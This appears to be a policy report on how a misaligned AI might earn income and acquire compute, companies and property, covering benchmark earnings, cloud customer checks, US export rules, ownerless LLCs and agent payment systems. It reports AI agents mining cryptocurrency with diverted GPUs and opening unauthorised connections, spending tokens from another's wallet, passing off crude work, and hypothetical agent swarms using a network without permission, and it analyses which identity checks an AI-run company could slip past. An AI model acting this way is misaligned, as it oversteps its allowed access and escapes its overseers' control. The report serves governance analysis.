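By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Opus 4.8 followed at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top score is a large improvement in nine months, and models released since may do better.

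Some of the improvement may come from the newer agents' more generous setup rather than from the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that these agents had up to 24 hours per project, a GPU where the job needed one and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project for the first agents to $50 for the newer ones, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

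An AI that has to pay for itself could lose money under these limits. Suppose an agent takes on a random $200 project, succeeds 15.8% of the time and earns nothing when it fails. It would earn about $32 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs the full $150, it would lose about $118 per attempt, and it would need to succeed 75% of the time to break even. With a project at the average price of $633, it would earn about $100 per attempt, still $50 less than its costs, and would need to succeed about 24% of the time to break even.

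An actual agent could do better than this. The Center for AI Safety set the cost limit high enough that most projects would not reach it, so the usual cost was lower. The agent could also choose its jobs. Early successes were mostly in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects, logos and report writing. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that took only such work might be profitable while failing at almost everything else.

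An AI agent might also be paid for poor work if clients don't check it carefully, though refunds and complaints could come later. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did.

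The benchmark excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and the agent doesn't have to win the job, open an account on a freelance platform or receive the money. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. An AI that fails at five projects out of six may also have to spend its income on human wages for the work it can't do.

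### Spending that nobody asked for

AI systems have also spent money and used equipment in ways their operators never intended. Accidents, side effects of training and deliberate acquisition can look much the same on a bill, so it helps to separate them when judging whether a system was gathering resources for itself.

The agent that ran up a $6,531 AWS bill in May 2026 did so by accident, while trying to do the job its operator had given it. In one day it spent almost two-thirds of the monthly income of the smallest AI considered earlier. It gained no lasting assets, because the servers were rented.

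Other cases of accidental spending differ mainly in how long they lasted. Branden Jenkins saw his $1,000 charge the same weekend, whereas Amazon took five months to detect its overrun. A spending limit would probably have prevented much of the waste in all three cases, since nothing suggests the agents would have tried to get round it.

ROME, the experimental agent that took GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, is harder to classify. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives the developers' account of the incident. They were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Their cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, used a firewall to monitor and filter network traffic. Early one morning the developers held an urgent meeting because the firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic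 looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some involved attempts to reach parts of the internal network.

The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations came back at irregular intervals, across several training runs. The developers compared the alert times with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorised remote connection to a computer outside the company's cloud.

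The provider's system flagged the activity, but the developers understood it only after the alerts had recurred. They had not noticed it from the measurements they used to follow the training. A spending limit would not have stopped ROME, because the developers had already paid for the chips. They write that the mining raised their operating costs, but they do not say by how much or how long it went on before the first alert.

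The agent had not been prompted to mine, and its tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, which leaves open how purposeful they were, since an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect may not. The logs show that the agent started the mining, so this was more than a faulty setting. But the developers' account does not cover where the mined coins went or whether the agent made any plans to use them, so for now it is safer to describe the mining as a side effect of training than as deliberate acquisition. The developers responded by building training examples in which an agent has similar opportunities for unsafe behaviour but chooses the safe action.

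The clearest case of deliberate acquisition is the OpenAI model that spent tokens from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet in June 2026, because it first considered whether doing so was acceptable. OpenAI took 91 days to discover the spending. But the tokens were worthless, the model took them to finish a task OpenAI had set, and there is no sign that it tried to keep any for later. To turn income into power, a misaligned AI would also have to keep what it took for a purpose of its own.

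## What do cloud companies check before and during a rental?

A cloud company that rents a server to a stranger knows what the customer entered in a form, whether the payment went through, and which machines ran and for how long. It may also receive complaints. It has no log of the customer's reasoning like the one OpenAI had in the wallet case.

A cloud company keeps the machines it rents out, so it has more control after the sale than most sellers do. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Janet Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage and can track each customer's use through ordinary billing. ("Infrastructure as a service" means renting out computers remotely.) But a provider will only use this power against a misaligned AI if it finds out that something is wrong with the customer.

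### A rental from the provider's side

Suppose the AI with $1 million a year wants to rent a server with eight H100s through a small company, at about $17,200 a month. The table lists the steps of such a rental in order, with the general position in US law.

| Stage | What the provider usually learns | Does US law require this check? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | A name, contact details and a country, as the customer gives them | No general duty to verify them, but sanctions law forbids serving listed people and companies |
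| Payment | That a card, bank account or other source of money works | Banks must check their own customers; the cloud company relies on this |
| Limits on new accounts | How much the customer wants, and sometimes why | No |
| Sales review of large orders | The customer's business, plans and ability to pay | No, apart from export controls |
| Billing records | The type and number of chips, and the hours used | Only as ordinary business records |
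| Monitoring for abuse | Suspicious traffic, and complaints from other people | No general duty |

The gap in the first row matters most. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wrote that US cloud companies were not required to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. A provider can compare a name with a sanctions list without learning whether the name is real. Some providers choose to ask for identity documents, and the AI models tested in 2025 were weak at passing such checks.

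Most early checks protect the provider against fraud and unpaid bills, so an AI that pays on time gives the provider little reason to look further. Large cloud companies commonly cap what a new account can rent, especially GPUs, and raise the cap on request or once the customer has a record of paying.

Egan and Heim write that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that customers who want thousands of GPUs have to request them in advance because the chips are scarce. They suspect that providers already do something like a customer check at this point to make sure they will be paid. The AI with $100 million a year would therefore probably have to satisfy a salesperson, who might want to see accounts and meet whoever signs the contract. An AI with $10,000 a month could rent a few chips without dealing with anybody.

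Billing produces the most reliable record. Eight GPUs running all month add up to 5,840 GPU-hours, and the provider knows the exact figure because it charges for every hour. But thousands of ordinary businesses also run AI models around the clock, so the provider can't tell from the bill whether a customer is one of them or an AI running a copy of itself.

Monitoring for abuse comes closer to detecting bad behaviour. For example, Alibaba Cloud's firewall gave the first warning of ROME's cryptocurrency mining. But a provider normally sends such warnings to the account holder, so if a misaligned AI operates the account, the AI receives them. The provider can still suspend the account, but an AI that only runs a model and pays its bills may never trigger a warning.

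### Large and small providers

Egan and Heim expected stricter checks to affect only a few providers. They named Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, AWS and Oracle as examples of companies with the most advanced computing power and the resources to check customers. Companies of this size can employ compliance staff and run automatic fraud detection across all their accounts.

Many smaller companies also rent out GPUs, and there is much less evidence about their checks. A small firm may have nobody whose job is to examine customers, but a firm with a few hundred chips may know all its customers personally, which AWS cannot. How strict sellers are probably also depends on the market. During the shortage in spring 2026 a seller could choose among customers, whereas a seller with unsold servers in November had more reason to accept a customer it doubted. This is a guess based on incentives,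 and confirming it would take test purchases or a survey.

Good checks at the largest companies would not be enough by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing over other providers or countries. Splitting the work up would be inconvenient for someone training a large model, who needs many connected chips in one place, but an AI that wants a single server needs only one provider to accept it.

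### The 2023 proposal for checking large buyers

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require customer checks modelled on those of banks. Their main concerns were that companies might develop dangerous models without the government knowing, and that military users in China could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total computing operations. The first one could be the amount used to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.
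2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into operations and keeps a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and checks the details against government registers.
4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for. The provider watches for changes that don't fit, such as a much larger order or signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
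5. The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. It cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without completing the checks.

One suggested risk factor is a customer's unclear source of funding. Such a customer might have to explain where its money came from or lose access. Explaining this would be difficult for an AI with no lawful owner, even if it had earned the money through ordinary work.

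In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI as the customer. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, for instance to copy itself, and they say measures should ensure that anyone accessing compute is a legitimate legal entity. This requirement would exclude an AI renting in its own name. It would help less if the AI acted through a registered company, which is a legal entity no matter who runs it.

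The threshold is also far above what a small AI would use. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training, or 3.1 × 10²² in a year. The threshold is therefore about 640 H100s running at full speed for a year. If each AI spent its whole income on H100s at $2.95 an hour, the one with $1 million a year would take more than 16 years to reach the threshold, and the one with $100 million would take about two months.

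The scheme might not cover even that AI, because Egan and Heim designed it for training models. They left the running of finished models for later work, and that includes an AI running copies of itself on rented servers.

### What providers can infer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes four possible roles for compute providers in regulating AI: keeping systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Its central technical finding is that providers can work out how much compute a customer uses and for what type of work, such as training a large model or running one. They can do this from non-confidential information they largely already have.

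A provider can tell from the bill how much computing power a customer uses, and can infer the type of work from how the customer uses the machines. Training a large model usually keeps a tightly connected group of chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from running a finished model tends to rise and fall with demand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data that providers already collect for commercial reasons.

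A provider could use this to catch a customer whose stated purpose is clearly false, such as one that claims to host websites but is training a large model. It would learn much less about a customer that says it runs language models and does run them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers a related check, in which a seller compares the buyer's declared use with its known line of business, and rates its effectiveness as low. A newly registered company with no public history gives the seller little to compare the declaration with, though the lack of history might make a careful seller hesitate.

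*Governing Through the Cloud* shows that providers could use existing data to answer certain questions, but not that they routinely do so. A provider that has records of a customer's chip-hours and network layout may use them only for billing.

### Privacy, cost and customers moving abroad

Customers often put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, so they want assurance that the provider won't look at this information. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim expect strong resistance to any scheme that weakens this protection, and compare it to Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. They argue that a provider can run the checks they propose using chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the GPUs are connected, without seeing code or data.

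That answer works well for measuring a workload's size but less well for establishing its purpose, and Egan and Heim concede that a customer's statement about purpose can be difficult to verify. The best evidence that a misaligned AI was using the server would be the details the provider agrees not to look at, such as the instructions an agent is following.

The objection that checks would cost too much comes from the experience of banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that checks on compute would cost far less because only a handful of customers would be above the threshold. Those customers would also have most of the paperwork ready, since their banks already require it.

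This reply depends on keeping the threshold high. Lowering it enough to include a customer with 39 H100s would bring in many ordinary businesses and raise the cost accordingly. Egan and Heim mention a compromise: a light identity check for every customer and a full investigation of only the largest. The light check would matter more for an AI with $1 million a year or less.

Strict rules in one country might also drive customers to providers in another. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, its providers could become less attractive, particularly to customers who care about privacy. But they argue that the United States is strong in both cloud computing and chips, so it could persuade other countries to adopt similar rules and, if necessary, threaten to withhold chips. They suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for countries'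 anti-money-laundering rules.

A law would also have to be enforced to make providers comply. From 1972, US banks had to report certain transactions, but regulators barely enforced the rule until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. Egan and Heim therefore recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them. They also want providers to share information, because no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. Competition law may restrict such sharing, so they ask the government to clarify what is allowed.

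### From customer identification to remote access

The US government had considered a broader identity check before Egan and Heim published their proposal. In January 2021, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify and record the identity of people opening accounts. The order was meant to combat malicious cyber activity, so it covered rented computing in general and had no threshold for large AI projects.

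Joe Biden's executive order on AI, number 14110, added to this in October 2023 by requiring the Commerce Department to propose rules on identifying foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* overstates the order by describing it as having imposed the identity checks itself. Under the rules the department proposed in January 2024, US cloud companies would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and would have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models.

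The department had not finalised the proposed rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the rule appears never to have taken effect. The 2021 order remained in place, but it directed the department to write a rule and didn't itself require cloud companies to identify anyone. Even the proposed rule would have required full identification only for foreign customers. An American company would have had to show little more than that it was American.

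Export controls have since gone further than the identification proposal did. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, revised its licensing policy for certain chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition for a licence was that the recipient run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

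A much wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but appeared able to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips, partly to serve these customers. The rule is meant to stop these rentals.

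### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule works mainly by controlling hardware sales. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of computing power to companies from certain countries. The unit is total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. "Aggregate TPP" is the total for a group of chips.

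The countries are those under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. The rule also applies to work done on such a company's behalf. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it can apply to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

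A data centre operator can't stay below the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even when the links are purely digital. But this test doesn't add up what a customer rents from unrelated companies, which is the problem Egan and Heim wanted providers to solve by sharing information.

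The treatment of missing information is stricter. A chip supplier must obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before selling. This should also affect people renting the chips, because a data centre that can't find out who owns its customers may have trouble buying more servers.

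Operators still have duties after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come under the rule if their use changes. A centre that was already providing this much compute to covered companies has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days, but the 90-day period applies only to these existing services.

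BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it explicit authority over such services. The bill has not become law, so a court might find that part of the rule goes beyond what Congress allowed.

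Enforcement may be difficult even if the rule survives. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They recommend having suppliers and independent auditors do much of the checking. They think a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This is reasonable for a rule meant to restrict thousands of chips, but an AI renting eight would be a much smaller target.

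### What the threshold means for the three incomes

National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, to exceed the threshold. The B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so it takes 223. At $2.95 an hour each, 758 H100s cost about $2,236 an hour, or $19.6 million a year.

| Income | H100s rented all year | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold | How long a year's income could rent 758 H100s |
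|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a month | 4.6 | 73,000 | 0.6% | 2 days |
| $1 million a year | 39 | 610,000 | 5% | 19 days |
| $100 million a year | 3,870 | 61 million | 510% | All year |

The last column is there because TPP measures how fast the chips can work, while Egan and Heim's threshold is based on the number of operations performed over time. A customer could in principle rent chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP for only a few days. The AI with $1 million a year could in theory afford this, but it would have to find a seller that had 758 connected chips and didn't insist on a longer contract.

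For most of what these AIs might do, only the richest one would be large enough to exceed the threshold alone. The threshold applies to the combined compute of all the listed-country companies using a data centre, so the operator has to count smaller customers from those countries too. But an AI whose company has no connection to a listed country doesn't count towards this total, however many chips it rents.

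The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, it covers chips exported or transferred abroad. All three AIs could therefore rent from American data centres without this rule requiring anyone to investigate who owned or controlled the customer.

### European and British duties

The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. For example, a developer has to notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't require a company that only rents out the chips to identify the customer. Britain doesn't appear to have a general requirement to identify customers either. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the British government to be especially sensitive to the burden of customer checks, because its policy at the time was to avoid unnecessary regulation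 of companies using AI.

Sanctions law bars cloud companies in Europe and Britain from serving people and companies on sanctions lists. The November rule may now affect their customer checks more than local AI law does, because it applies to US-controlled chips wherever the data centre is. Katten writes that European data centres can keep buying and using US hardware for ordinary customers, but should check for links to the listed countries. It says arrangements such as large dedicated clusters and opaque resellers could require a licence.

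### Which country, and which human?

Suppose an AI with no lawful owner controls a company that rents GPUs from a data centre in Europe. To satisfy its chip supplier, the data centre asks who owns the company. Holland & Knight thinks the supplier must consider control as well as ownership, so the data centre may also ask who runs it. The rule is most likely to expose such an AI when the company can't name anyone, because that would look suspicious.

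The data centre checks whether a customer's owner or controller is connected to a listed country. If not, it has learned what the rule requires. The law firms' accounts describe no duty to establish that the named owner makes the company's decisions, or even knows about them. The question also covers control by people from certain countries, not control by software, so a company controlled by an AI could answer truthfully and pass.

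For a broader check, the provider might ask for a human who accepts responsibility for the account, confirm that this person has authority over it, and contact them again when the use changes. Egan and Heim's proposal is close to this because it covers directors, beneficial owners, funding and continued monitoring. But it applies in full only above a threshold designed for training frontier models, and the US government has not adopted it.

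The November rule could still make a broader check easier to introduce. Katten advises data centres to screen beneficial owners, obtain statements about how customers will use the compute, add up how much each customer group has, and include the right to audit and suspend customers in their contracts. An operator that follows this advice will have records and powers it could use for other purposes. But the advice is meant to prevent export violations, so an operator may see little reason to apply it thoroughly to a customer with a few chips and no foreign connection.

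A check made when an account is opened can also go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald consider enhanced customer checks a good way to screen buyers before export, but say they cannot serve as continuing monitoring. A provider may correctly identify the person who opens an account but not know, a year later, that an AI agent has taken over the decisions. The agent may not have done anything wrong by then, since many customers want their agents to manage rented servers.

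Better identity checks would make little difference for an AI inside a firm, because the provider has already identified a responsible human. If the AI adds one server for its own ends, the provider sees only a larger order, and that human may not know about the server. The provider might help most by sending an itemised bill, as long as somebody at the firm other than the AI reads it.

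## Who would own the accounts, companies and property?

Renting a server may take little identification, but an AI with no lawful owner has to put a bank account, a lease or the title to a building in the name of a human or a company. That human or company then gets legal rights over what the AI has paid for.

### Why an AI needs someone else's name

US law treats software as property, however capable it is. The law professor Lynn LoPucki concludes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that an algorithm therefore cannot own anything or legally bind humans to carry out its decisions. It also cannot appoint a human to sign on its behalf, because only a person can be a principal or an agent in agency law, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

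Suppose an AI emails a landlord and agrees to rent a workshop for $2,000 a month. If a firm has delegated such decisions to the AI, the lease will normally bind the firm. Under US agency law, a program is generally considered a tool of whoever uses it, so the firm is bound much as if a manager had sent the email.

If the AI has no lawful owner, it is unclear who the tenant is. A court might decide that there was never a valid lease or look for the human who launched the AI. Either way, the AI would have no right to the workshop that it could ask a court to enforce, and it couldn't sue to get its deposit back. The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks the designer of such a system could be liable for the harm it causes and possibly for the contracts it breaks (*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, 2014). Qu and colleagues point to a 2025 case in which a federal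 judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers.

### What a cryptocurrency wallet changes

A bank decides who can use an account by checking its customer's identity. Whoever has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, which is a secret number, can sign payments from it. The computers that run the network check the signature and add the payment to a shared ledger, but they don't check whether a human signed it. Bitcoin's inventor found a way for these computers to agree on the order of payments, so nobody can spend the same coin twice even though no bank keeps the record.

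Software can receive and spend money without a bank by using a cryptocurrency wallet. Bayern's example is a program that stores backup files for customers who pay in bitcoin, then uses the bitcoin to pay for the storage. Qu and colleagues build their self-sovereign agent around a wallet so that it doesn't need a bank, and add that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the underlying network. A wallet is enough for the first step of conversion, receiving money, and for the second, spending it, if the seller accepts cryptocurrency.

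Having the key to a wallet does not make the AI the legal owner of the money in it. If somebody copies the key and empties the wallet, the AI can't sue the thief. Bayern suggests that a court could enforce a judgment against such a system by getting into the computer it runs on and seizing the key. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can usually freeze the tokens held at a particular address without the key. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but its price varies a lot, so an AI holding it would find it harder to be sure of covering its monthly bills.

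Ordinary money is harder for software to use. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an AI agent can't simply enter a transaction in conventional finance, because someone has to open an account, go through identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable. Decentralised finance, in which programs on a shared ledger provide services such as lending and trading, already lets software take part without these steps, and Gong expects agents to experiment there first. But most landlords want to be paid through a bank, and in the United States and the EU, the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into bank money have to check who their customers are.

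### Could software run a company that nobody owns?

A company is a legal person, so an AI that controlled one could hold accounts and property in the company's name. A company normally has human owners who can replace whoever runs it. Bayern argued in 2014 that US law might allow a limited liability company (LLC) with no owners.

The owners of an LLC are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. In Bayern's scheme, the agreement gives legal effect to decisions made by software, and the founder then leaves the company. The company could still own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer.

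Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Whether it would survive its founder's departure may therefore depend on whether its operating agreement can override this rule. The law lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Bayern concludes that an agreement can override it, though he concedes that the omission may be an oversight.

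Bayern had fairly harmless businesses in mind. He suggests that a network of vending machines might charge less if it had no owner expecting a profit.

LoPucki finds the idea much more alarming. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions without human participation and no human can modify the software any longer. The company gives the software an identity, so people can trade with it without realising that no human is in charge. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because a court can't imprison software.

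He also doubts that governments would stop them. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere, and the law of the place where it registers governs its internal affairs. Governments compete for the fees, which made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A government that banned algorithmic entities might therefore just lose business to one that didn't.

LoPucki probably overstates how hard an algorithmic entity would be to punish. A misaligned AI needs money to keep running, so freezing its funds could stop it more effectively than a fine would stop most companies. Qu and colleagues recommend making an agent's assets available to pay for the harm it does, while keeping the people who enabled or profited from it partly liable.

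### Scherer's reply, and what the courts have decided

Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer thinks a company stops being an LLC once it has no members. He also thinks the frequent references to members and managers show that legislators expected somebody to fill those roles. LoPucki also calls Bayern's claim about memberless companies questionable under both statutes Bayern relies on, but thinks other arrangements could achieve the same result.

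Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a statute's definition of an LLC does not override the detailed rules that follow it. New York's law describes situations in which an LLC continues for a time without members, and Virginia's mentions LLCs that have no members when they are formed. Bayern adds that one favourable state would be enough, because other states generally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

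Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording, but a rule written for temporary gaps is weak evidence that legislators meant to allow permanent ones. A judge who thought the result absurd could probably find a reason to reject it.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. Registries haven't tested it either, because under the model law the state receives only a short certificate with details such as the company's name and address. A registry could accept that certificate without knowing the operating agreement's terms on software.

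Other kinds of company offer less room for the argument. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Wyoming has special rules for companies organised around blockchain software, and a law clinic has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of one (Brooklyn Law School, *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI*, 2025), but this doesn't establish that the state would accept such an arrangement.

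### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personality for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses the reasons behind the Idaho and Utah laws. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same and also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. It was still before the legislature at the start of 2026 and would lapse at the end of that year if it did not pass.

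These laws don't clearly defeat Bayern's argument, because the legal person in his scheme is the company and the AI only makes its decisions. A court could still use them as evidence that the legislature never meant software to get the benefits of legal personhood indirectly. The Ohio bill bears more directly on his scheme because it deals with who may run a company.

Even if Bayern is right, an ownerless company would have trouble opening a bank account. Before accepting a company as a customer, US banks have to identify a human with significant responsibility for managing it, and an AI-run company with no members or managers could not truthfully name one. An AI that wants a bank account is therefore more likely to need a company with at least a nominal human manager.

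### How shell companies are exposed

Many people use companies to conceal their identity for ordinary reasons such as privacy. LoPucki cites a 2015 *New York Times* investigation which found that shell companies made three-quarters of the home purchases above $5 million in Los Angeles over three years. The seller of an expensive house would therefore not find it strange to deal with a company and its lawyer.

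In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up shell companies check their customers' identities. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

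The study is old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. A reply that asks for no documents also doesn't prove that the sale would have gone through, and a company that nobody has checked still has to pass a bank's checks to open an account. The table lists the main checks that might reveal who is behind a company, with their status in late 2026.

| Check | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
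|---|---|---|
| US federal ownership register | The company's beneficial owners | Companies formed in the United States have been exempt since March 2025 |
| UK company register | Proof of identity from directors and controlling owners | Compulsory for new directors since November 2025, with a year for existing ones to comply |
| EU ownership registers | The company's beneficial owners | In operation, with limited public access; stricter common rules start in July 2027 |
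| Bank checks | The humans who own or control the company | In force in the United States, Britain and the EU |
| US tax registration | A human "responsible party" | In force |

The American register covered domestic companies only briefly. In 2018, when Congress had been considering a disclosure law for nine years, LoPucki saw little chance that it would pass. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began filing in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which was nearly all of those covered. Foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, but they don't have to name their American owners. If an AI controlled a Delaware company today, the federal register would probably have no entry for the company.

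Britain's company registry, Companies House, used to accept directors' names largely on trust. It now requires proof of identity, and every British company must have at least one human director. The identity check should expose a director who doesn't exist, but it doesn't show whether a real director makes the decisions.

The EU's registers of company owners became less public in 2022, when its highest court ruled that public access violated owners' privacy. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply to see the records. EU-wide rules that start in July 2027 will ban cryptocurrency companies from providing anonymous accounts, although an AI could still hold the key to a wallet itself.

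Banks have an advantage over registries because they see money move after a company opens its account. A US bank that finds a payment suspicious has to report it to the Treasury and generally may not tell the customer. The report flags the payment, but somebody still has to understand it and act. Financial institutions file more than four million of these reports a year, so most cannot get much individual attention.

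Tax filings add another record, because a US company needs a tax number for most purposes and the application must name a human who controls the company or its money. The tax office may later compare the company's income with its returns, though this can take years. Earning $1 million a year and filing nothing is therefore a considerable risk, but the office has little reason to ask who makes a company's decisions if the company pays its taxes.

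All five checks end once they identify a person, so they are better at detecting a missing or invented owner than a real one who takes instructions from an AI.

### Payment systems for AI agents

Payment companies are meanwhile making it easier for AI agents to spend money on behalf of their users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe several of the new systems. One is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started and which works in four stages:

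1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a set of data.
2. The site replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and instructions for paying.
3. The agent pays from its wallet.
4. The agent repeats the request and receives the data.

The agent doesn't need an existing billing relationship with the seller. This is convenient for small digital purchases, but the seller may learn nothing about the buyer except its wallet address.

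Adoption was uneven in early 2026. Mao and colleagues rated the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, as the most mature, and it was already running on Tempo's live network. x402 had early users, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol had been announced but had no widely adopted implementation. Agents on another platform had reportedly paid each other more than $3 million without anyone holding the money until the work was done. Nobody has audited that figure, but if it is roughly right, the total is about three years' income for the AI that earns $1 million a year.

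### "Know your agent"

"Know your agent" extends the know-your-customer idea to software, so that anyone dealing with an AI agent can find out which human or organisation is responsible for it. Gong lists it as one way to govern agents' payments, along with keeping audit records and letting the agent refer difficult cases to a human.

Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and think it is harder to establish than it sounds. In their hypothetical example, a household assistant launches 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Agents built on other companies' models join in, and the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility for the decision.

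One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a new kind of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an AI's action would count as the company's only if the AI used that certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permission to use it, and every valid action would be traceable to the human owner.

The proposal also relies on incentives. The company would own the computing and money its AIs need, so the AIs should want to avoid lawsuits that could take these away. This may work for an AI that expects to be caught, but a misaligned AI that expected to go undetected would have less reason to hold back, and it would lawfully control a company's assets in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues also argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough, since the AIs that most need a responsible owner are probably the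 least likely to register one.

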